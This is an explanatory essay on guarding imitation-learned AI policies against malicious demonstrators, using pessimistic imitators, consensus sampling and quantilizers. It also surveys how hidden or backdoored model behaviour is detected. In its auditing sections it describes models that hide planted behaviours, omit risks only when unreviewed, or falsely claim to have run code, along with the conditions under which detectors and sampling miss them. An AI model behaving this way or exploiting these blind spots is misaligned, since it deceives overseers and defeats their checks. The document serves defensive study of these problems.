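Michael Cohen announced the work in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and much of the discussion was about how often the imitator would have to ask. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a bad case with N equally likely models, of which one is correct. At each of N decisions, a different model disagrees with all the others. The dissenting model is wrong every time but one, and that time all the others predict the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell in advance which decision that will be, so to be safe it has to ask all N times. The number of requests therefore grows as 1/w, where w is the prior probability of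 the correct model, and Christiano thought w might be smaller than 2^(−10^14).

Cohen replied that this case seemed far-fetched. He expected most wrong models to make ordinary mistakes early on and quickly lose weight, so the number of requests would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, at least at first. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a rule that needs fewer requests when there are only two actions. If dangerous models have a total prior weight of at most ε, the learner can act without asking whenever the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε. If the true model has a weight of at least δ, this takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. Christiano agreed that the rule works for demonstrators who never act randomly, but he assigned significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. Kosoy also noted in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that ε and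 δ are hard to determine.

### Why not use an ordinary imitator?

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models by weight instead of taking the minimum. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping an agent close to such an imitator constrains it very little in new situations. Any model of the demonstrators has a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then maximizes the proxy score. Until then, both make the same predictions, so the data can't lower the variant's weight relative to the original's.

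If the variant's program is Δ bits longer than the original's, and each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, the variant has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes the score therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues. If Δ is 20, this limit is about 14 nats.

More training data barely helps, because new simple events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

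In the teacher experiment, the language model Mixtral was both the base policy and the simulated student. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base policy, the teacher that had learned to stay silent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewarded turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't force every reply to be empty. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the untuned teacher to the 10-nat one 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat one 88.7% of the time. Mixtral isn't an exact Bayesian imitator, and silence isn't the clever long-term strategy in the theorem. The experiment therefore supports only part of the argument, mainly that an agent can switch to a simple behavior without diverging much from its base policy.

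The pessimistic imitator closes this gap. As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator's probabilities are no higher than the demonstrator's, so an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator. Any agent within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the demonstrator.

The same reasoning applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its probability under the demonstrator. If it ranks "ask" lowest, it asks only when the imitator's other actions have a total probability below q. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer built on the imitator in the earlier example would never ask, because the other actions have a total probability of 0.7.

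### Malice in the pool

All of these guarantees compare the imitator with the demonstrator, so they don't protect against a malicious demonstrator. If the demonstrator is the whole invoice office and 1% of its behavior is fraud, the imitator may commit fraud in 1% of episodes. The imitator becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, because the remaining models all converge on a 1% fraud rate for this office. Its requests for help can also go to the fraudster. Cohen and colleagues say their method could prevent an outcome if the demonstrators never attempt it.

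Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) keep this limitation in an agent that needs less supervision, described in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The agent maximizes reward most of the time. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very large loss, so after a long run of good rewards it expects that a new scheme could add little and might bring that loss. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, with a probability that shrinks to 1% per step by the millionth step.

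Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, nearly all the time. They also prove that its reward-maximizing part never causes a simple kind of event that no mentor has caused. Extra mentors can therefore improve performance, but the guarantee covers only events that every mentor has avoided. Once a malicious mentor has committed fraud, the theorem no longer rules out fraud by the agent.

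### Five groups, one of them malicious

A designer can protect against malice by comparing demonstrators. Suppose a company divides its clerks into five groups, trains a separate clone on each, and combines the clones' probabilities for each action. One group is malicious, but the company doesn't know which. The table shows a bill with no matching order.

| | Reject | Call the supplier | Approve | Ask a person |
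|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest group 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% | |
| Honest group 2 | 50% | 49% | 1% | |
| Honest group 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Honest group 4 | 55% | 42% | 3% | |
| Malicious group | 0% | 0% | 100% | |
| Average | 47% | 32% | 21% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second-highest | 57% | 40% | 3% | 0% |

The average lets the malicious group add up to 20 percentage points to any action. The minimum never gives an action more probability than the lowest any group gives it, but it lets one group veto everything. Here the malicious group gives zero probability to both sensible actions, so the combined policy can only ask.

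The second-highest rule gives each action the second-highest of its five probabilities. If these add up to more than 1, as they do here (1.05), the rule scales them down to add up to 1. If they add up to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to asking.

This rule never gives an action a higher probability than the highest any honest group gives it. Only one group is malicious, so at least one of the two highest probabilities for any action comes from an honest group. The second-highest is no higher than that group's probability, and scaling down only lowers it. A quantilizer built on the combined policy therefore gives each action at most 1/q times its highest probability under any honest group. The malicious group also can't block an action that two honest groups support.

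If two of the five groups might be malicious, the company can use the third-highest probability instead. But if those two groups withhold support from an action, all three honest groups have to back it.

The limit applies to each action separately, which leaves two weaknesses. First, the probabilities of different mistakes can add up. If each of the four honest groups makes a different mistake 1% of the time, and the malicious group makes all four often, the combined policy may make mistakes nearly 4% of the time. Second, the combined policy can complete a harmful sequence that no honest group would complete. Suppose a fraud takes three steps. At each step, a different honest group goes ahead 90% of the time, the other three always refuse, and the malicious group always goes ahead. The second-highest probabilities at each step are then 0.9 for going ahead and 1 for refusing, which scale to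 47% and 53%, so the combined policy completes the fraud about 11% of the time.

The division into groups matters as much as the rule for combining the clones. If one clerk recorded all 100 frauds in the invoice records and the company divides the records by clerk, the frauds are all in one group. Clones trained on the other four groups reject every bill with no matching order, so the second-highest probability of approval is zero, compared with 67% for a clone of all the records. If the company shuffles the records before dividing them, each group gets about 20 fraudulent approvals and 10 honest rejections. All five clones then approve about 67% of such bills, and no way of combining them helps. The majority assumption still applies, but to groups instead of recordings.

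### Learning from agreement in practice

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on language models. They fine-tuned one model on each data source, combined the models' probabilities for each next word fragment, and used the combination to write new training answers. They then trained a fresh model on those answers, so the finished system runs only one model.

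In one test, two sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. A model trained from the minimum of the two kept the joke in 94.1% of its answers and never produced either unwanted word in 320 tries. The method also worked on subliminal learning, where the training data contains nothing for a filter to detect. Two sources carried hidden preferences for pandas and eagles, and the final model's excess preference for these animals was only 0.55 percentage points. This test used a rule that returns to the original model's probabilities wherever the sources disagree about the direction of a change. The rule is an alternative to asking, but it needs an original model that behaves acceptably.

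Narang and colleagues scale probabilities up when they add up to less than 1, so that the model always answers. This breaks the guarantee. In one of their examples, two models give an option 5% and 15%, but the minimum rule gives it 38% after scaling. Assigning the missing probability to abstention would have kept the option at 5%.

They also prove that a KL penalty toward several models at once only averages them. The best policy is the ordinary average or a rescaled geometric mean, depending on the direction of the penalty, and either can keep part of a probability increase that only one source caused.

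### Consensus sampling

The three-step fraud got through because the rule looked for agreement at each step instead of on the whole episode. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, require agreement on complete outputs. Their algorithm takes k models and a number s of them that the designer believes are safe, without knowing which:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
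2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives that output.
3. Return the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest, divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise try again, and abstain after R failed rounds.

Each draw produces output y with the average probability that the k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability in step 3 gives the chance that a given round returns y, which is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to y. That average can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Over R rounds, the probability of returning an output from any set of unsafe outputs is therefore at most R times the set's average probability under the safe models. This bound doesn't require a definition of "unsafe".

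When s = 4, one round results in approval of the unmatched bill 1.5% of the time, exactly the honest groups' average, and abstention 30% of the time. Three rounds cut abstention to under 3% and raise approval to 2.1%.

Each round abstains with probability 1 − Z, where Z is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give an output, summed over all possible outputs. With three models, two of them safe, Z depends on how much the safe models overlap, measured by summing the smaller of their two probabilities over all outputs. If this overlap is at least 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the algorithm abstains in all R rounds with probability at most 0.9^R. Reducing that to 1% takes 44 rounds. The risk is then at most ten times that of the safe models, rather than 44 times, because the increase can never exceed a factor of 1/Z.

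Kalai and colleagues prove that no method has both a lower abstention rate and a lower worst-case risk than consensus sampling. They tested it on three image generators, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a generator at random would leak the number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two safe generators were copies of the same model, which is the best possible case for overlap. Even then, theory predicts that a single round abstains half the time, because the malicious generator gives ordinary images zero probability.

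Real demonstrators overlap far less. Suppose that at each step, two groups follow a shared procedure 90% of the time and their own separate habits the other 10%. The chance that a 100-step episode from one group could also have come from the other is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. When Narang and colleagues ran consensus sampling on their joke-writing models, it abstained on every request.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) simulated groups that included malicious models. Plain consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs when fewer than half of the models were malicious and in 83% when they colluded. The paper's own version never abstains, and it reports that outputs from safe models rose about fivefold, though this measure counts abstentions as failures. The share of runs that returned an output from an unsafe model also rose, from about 8% to 17% with a malicious minority and from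 about 16% to 32% with collusion. A cautious agent's base policy should probably keep the abstentions.

### What caution costs

Rules that require agreement also remove rare skills. In another of Narang and colleagues' tests, only three of four sources taught the joke, and the minimum rule produced it in none of 128 answers. Requiring support from only three of the four models brought it back in 104. But under the same rule, bad medical answers rose from 1 to 13 to 36 out of 80 as the number of sources teaching bad advice rose from one to two to three.

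If only one group of clerks can spot a certain kind of forgery, the second-highest rule discards that group's skill just as it would discard fraud by a single group. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. The company could send such disagreements to an expert, but that takes more of the expert's time.

Agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often four models from different families gave the same answer. On 500 mathematics problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and those answers were 99.5% correct. On harder competition problems, they agreed only a third of the time. On two difficult tests of general knowledge and science, unanimous answers were only 70% and 77% correct. These questions have short answers, so agreement would presumably be even rarer on long office tasks.

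Each of these rules fails if people collude across more groups than it allows for. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor could pose as several sources, and they haven't tested sources that adapt their data to a known rule. A fraudster with two accounts in different groups would defeat the second-highest rule. A company can make this harder by putting people who share a manager, a supplier or a computer login in the same group, but that leaves fewer independent groups.

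Separate clones also need more data. Each trains on about a fifth of the recordings, so if a clone's error is inversely proportional to the number of episodes, each clone's error is about five times what it would be with all the recordings. The second-highest rule can remove an error that only one clone makes, but not if the malicious group deliberately makes the same choice.

Abstaining is safe only if waiting is safe and someone trustworthy can answer. An outsider who can create unusual situations can force the learner to ask for help. Christiano also worried that many cautious systems might all fail at once by stopping.

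The pessimistic imitator is impractical to implement exactly, because it would have to track the weight of every possible model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, several models trained separately on the same data, may be a step toward a practical version. They are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Five models trained in similar ways may all assign high probability to the same wrong action in a new situation, so even the lowest of their probabilities would be high.

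## How could anyone check that a learned base policy is safe to select from?

Weighting, filtering and abstention all depend on assumptions about the demonstrators that can fail unnoticed, so a designer will also want to test the finished policy. The simplest test is to run it many times and look for bad behavior.

### How many clean samples are enough?

If a policy behaves badly with probability p, the chance that n independent samples contain no bad behavior is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So a designer who sees no bad behavior in n samples can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

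Suppose the designer will accept bad behavior in 0.1% of a quantilizer's output at q = 0.01. In the worst case, selection multiplies the base policy's rate of bad behavior by 100, so that rate has to be below one in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 clean samples. At five minutes per invoice episode, inspecting them would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A designer who planned in advance to tolerate one bad sample would need about 474,000 samples.

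Auditing the recordings can't replace this test. The company has 10,000 of them, so even a perfect audit that found no fraud would show only that the clerks' fraud rate is below 0.03%. Selection at q = 0.01 could raise a rate of 0.03% to 3%.

Inspecting what the quantilizer selects takes much less work. About 3,000 outputs, all clean, are enough to show that fewer than 0.1% of its selections are bad. The computer still has to draw about 300,000 samples to produce them, but people read only those 3,000, which takes 250 hours. This test also doesn't rely on the worst-case assumption, so it will correctly pass a base policy with many bad actions if those actions score poorly.

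However, the result holds only for the score, the value of q and the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the policy commits a slow kind of fraud in 5% of episodes, all of them below the cut, so that none appear in the 3,000 outputs. If the company later ranks episodes by how rarely suppliers complain, the same fraud could fill the whole top 1%, because the invented suppliers never complain. Lowering q also adds risk. A clean test at q = 0.01 could still miss bad actions with a total base probability of 0.001%, and at q = 0.001 those could make up 1% of the output. The designer has to repeat the test after every change to the selection step.

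### What sampling can't find

Sampling finds only behavior that the test situations bring out. Suppose the policy always pays one fraudulent supplier, whose bills make up one in 10,000 test cases. A test of 3,000 outputs has only about a 26% chance of including at least one of these bills. In real use, the supplier decides how many bills to send.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five language models with this kind of flaw. One left out obvious risks, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. They tried ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behavior, collecting 100 replies per technique from each model. The flawed models showed the behavior no more often than clean ones.

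Searching for a backdoor trigger without knowing what it is can work, but slowly. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two such methods. Repeating the same prompt found a trigger in 10 of 1,200 attempts. Feeding each reply back in as the next input found one in 23 of 1,067, but also raised two false alarms on clean models.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognizes every bad output. If the inspector recognizes a share s of them, n clean samples show only that the rate is below 3/(sn). An inspector who misses half of the fraud needs twice as many samples, and one who can't recognize it at all will never have enough. The company can estimate s by planting known frauds among the samples, but the estimate covers only the kinds of fraud it thought to plant.

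### Looking for hidden behavior directly

Researchers who audit language models have tried to do better than sampling, with mixed success. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior. When the investigator used ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. With the best extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue, this rose to 58.0%.

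Most of that improvement came from models that had learned their behavior by reading documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and the benefit nearly vanished after stronger training against confession. Tools that read a model's internal activations made almost no difference for the demonstration-trained models, with about 34% success with or without them. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a cloned base policy, which also learns from demonstrations. But the investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one would probably do better.

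Kane and colleagues trained a suspect model on open examples of a behavior, but updated only a small, random part of its parameters. A model that already had the behavior hidden tended to pick it up faster. With 5% of the parameters updated, all five flawed models ended up showing their behavior more than their clean counterparts did. Without clean counterparts for comparison, the method still worked for four of the five.

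The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6 sometimes says it has run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of the parameters brought out 64% as much of this behavior as full training did, but none of two other bad behaviors. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must guess the behavior. The share of parameters also has to be right, because training too few teaches nothing and training them all erases the difference. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

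Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need to guess. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a trusted model and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run both models on a broader collection of prompts.
3. Look at the prompts where the two differ most, since the ordinary prompts didn't teach the trusted model what the suspect does there.

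One suspect quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. Its trigger prompts differed by 204 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts did, while prompts that nearly matched the trigger differed by only 3.7 more. The signal was much weaker for a suspect whose political slant appeared only when a user both claimed a government job and asked for a policy position. There, the figures were 7.0 for trigger prompts and 3.7 for near matches. The broader collection of prompts also has to include some that come close to the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such groups themselves.

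Another kind of scanner looks for poisoned training examples that a model has memorized and can be made to repeat. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in one of their own models, where one of 512 samples related to the hidden behavior.

Some detectors examine the model's weights instead of its behavior. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor it was tried on, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models. After a correction for differences in training, it flagged none of the six. With so few clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

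Detectors that work on simple triggers can fail on complicated ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), common methods that look for unusual activations did very well on simple triggers but little better than chance on triggers that depended on context. The paper's own method was almost perfect on the context-dependent triggers.

The longest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reports that weight analysis was much less effective on large models and that techniques for one type of AI often fail on another. Reconstructing the trigger from the finished model was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing. The program also found that models can develop exploitable shortcuts that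 nobody planted. Several newer methods do better on language models, but mostly on flaws that the researchers had planted themselves. A high detection rate on such flaws is weak evidence that a detector would notice a fraud devised by someone else.

### Bounds from the demonstrations themselves

A more formal approach is to calculate how far a policy could fall short of what the demonstrators wanted. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, use the example of a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. A person shows it how to lift someone with a back injury, and the robot has to work out whether its factory settings are good enough for this patient. Their method infers what the person was trying to achieve:

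1. Sample many possible reward functions, favoring those that best explain the demonstrations.
2. For each one, compute how much less reward the robot's policy earns than the best possible policy.
3. Sort these losses and read off a high percentile, moving up a few places to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile is the 950th-smallest loss, and using the 961st instead gives 95% confidence that the percentile is not underestimated. If that loss is too large, the robot can look for a policy with a smaller loss or ask for more demonstrations. Brown and Niekum also describe a simpler worst-case bound, but it is usually very loose because it allows for reward functions that the demonstrations make extremely unlikely.

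A designer could apply this calculation to the quantilizer itself, without multiplying anything by 1/q. But the method's assumptions fit poorly when the group includes bad demonstrators. It assumes the demonstrator is imperfectly pursuing a single reward, and measures the policy against that reward. A fraudster's recordings are evidence for a reward that values fraud, so a policy that steals could get an excellent bound.

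The reward also has to be a weighted sum of features the designer has listed. If no feature records whether a bill is real, every sampled reward scores real and invented bills alike. The method requires a model of how each action changes the state, and it has to solve the task again for every sampled reward. That was feasible in the small simulated navigation task Brown and Niekum used, but it would be much harder for office work.

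### Controlling where demonstrations come from

Bad behavior is hard to find in a finished policy, so it makes sense to keep it out of the recordings. People paid to produce training data sometimes cut corners. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarizing task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste reduced the figure by about half.

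The AI-assisted summaries were good, so filtering for quality would tend to keep them. They were also very similar to one another, and a method that treats consistency as a sign of skill might therefore give them extra weight. The researchers also found that workers who had been asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information.

Futurism describes worse problems at Scale AI, which supplies training data. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., a program that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's AI received gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning from contributors between March 2023 and April 2024.

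Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the training work. Reviewers have to judge by eye because their instructions call AI detectors unreliable. They are also not allowed to tell workers what made them suspicious, since that would make cheating easier to hide.

One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage training. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That may be right when training averages over all raters, but a few hundred consistent examples can be enough to teach a model a behavior for a rare situation.

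Vetting demonstrators in advance would catch some of this, but the contractor who chose bad responses had presumably passed any checks. A record of who supplied each demonstration is useful even when vetting fails. If an auditor reads 300 of the 10,000 invoice recordings at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 frauds is among them. If that recording has the clerk's name attached, the company can go straight to the other frauds instead of reading the remaining 9,700 recordings.

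The record also needs protection. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI managed projects in documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The files included lists of workers suspected of cheating, and some workers had been banned by mistake. A malicious worker who could edit such a list could shift the blame to someone else.

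The company can also cap each person's share of the data at c. If the clone copies people in proportion to their recordings, one malicious person can then account for at most c/q of a quantilizer's output. This limit is weak when q is small. At q = 0.01, keeping one person's fraud under 0.1% of the output would take at least 100,000 demonstrators.

Capping each person's weight within each kind of situation gives more protection. The fraudster made 100 of the 150 recorded decisions on bills with no matching order. If the company reduces the weight of those decisions until they make up 10% of the total, the clone approves such bills 10% of the time instead of 67%. The cap works only if enough other people made honest decisions in the same kind of situation. Where only one person has handled a situation, no weighting can meet the cap, and the system should ask for help.

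Finally, the company can keep a set of thoroughly verified recordings out of training. These can guide the choice between candidate policies, and a policy cloned from them could serve as the trusted model in Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison. But if the designer weighted a policy's demonstrations by their resemblance to these recordings, the recordings can't also provide an independent test of that policy.

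### After finding a bad demonstrator

Once the company has identified the fraudster, it can delete that person's recordings and retrain the policy. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the trained policy instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such edits with full retraining in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*.

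In the main experiment, a robot arm had to put a cup in its place. Of the 130 demonstrations, 30 consistently taught it to let go at the wrong point, which knocked things over. The experiment tested one policy trained from scratch and one adapted from a large pretrained model, with 20 trials for each version.

| Version of the policy | Successes, trained from scratch | Successes, adapted from a large model |
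|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Retrained without the 30 bad ones | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Edited toward the good actions at the point of release | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Trained further on the good demonstrations | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Trained to predict the bad demonstrations worse | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The edit at the point of release left most of the bad demonstrations' influence in place, although it looks nearly as good as retraining. In the policy trained from scratch, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original and retrained policies' actions around the release. A test of which demonstrations a policy learned from still identified the 30 bad ones perfectly. None of the edits that Li and colleagues checked matched retraining on both behavior and this test.

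The 20 trials also provide little evidence about rare behavior. The edited policy never knocked the cup over in the old way, but this shows only that the rate of that failure is below about 14%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still produce the failure every time if the score favored it.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and 80 of its 286 training episodes were mirror images that led to the wrong place. The policy succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% after retraining without the mirrored episodes. The edit that had worked on the cup couldn't be used here because it needs good and bad demonstrations that start out alike and then diverge. Training the policy to be worse at predicting the mirrored episodes raised its success rate by only 1.6 points at the planned strength, which could be chance. A stronger version raised it by between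 2 and 12 points but made the policy considerably worse at predicting the good episodes.

Li and colleagues also compared 14 methods on a simulated can-moving task, and only their own edit recovered any of the lost success. Another method made the bad demonstrations almost undetectable, but the policy no longer worked.

All of these methods need to know which demonstrations to remove. Ranking demonstrations by the policy's loss on them found all 60 bad ones in a set the researchers had constructed. When the bad demonstrations came from operators who were worse at the task, only 43% of the demonstrations it flagged were bad. Reese and colleagues also consider completely removing a planted behavior an unsolved problem.

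Retraining is therefore the safest response to a bad demonstrator. The company can retrain only if it has kept the original recordings and reliably noted who made each one. It also has to remove any later training data that the contaminated policy helped produce.
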